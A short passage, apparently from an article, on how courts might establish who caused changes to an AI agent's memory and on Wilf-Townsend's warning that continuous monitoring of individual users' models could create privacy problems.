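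Courts would also need evidence of who caused the change. Replaying the memory without the agent's conversations could provide this evidence, but only if the operator has kept the text. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual users' models and warns that such monitoring could cause its own privacy problems.
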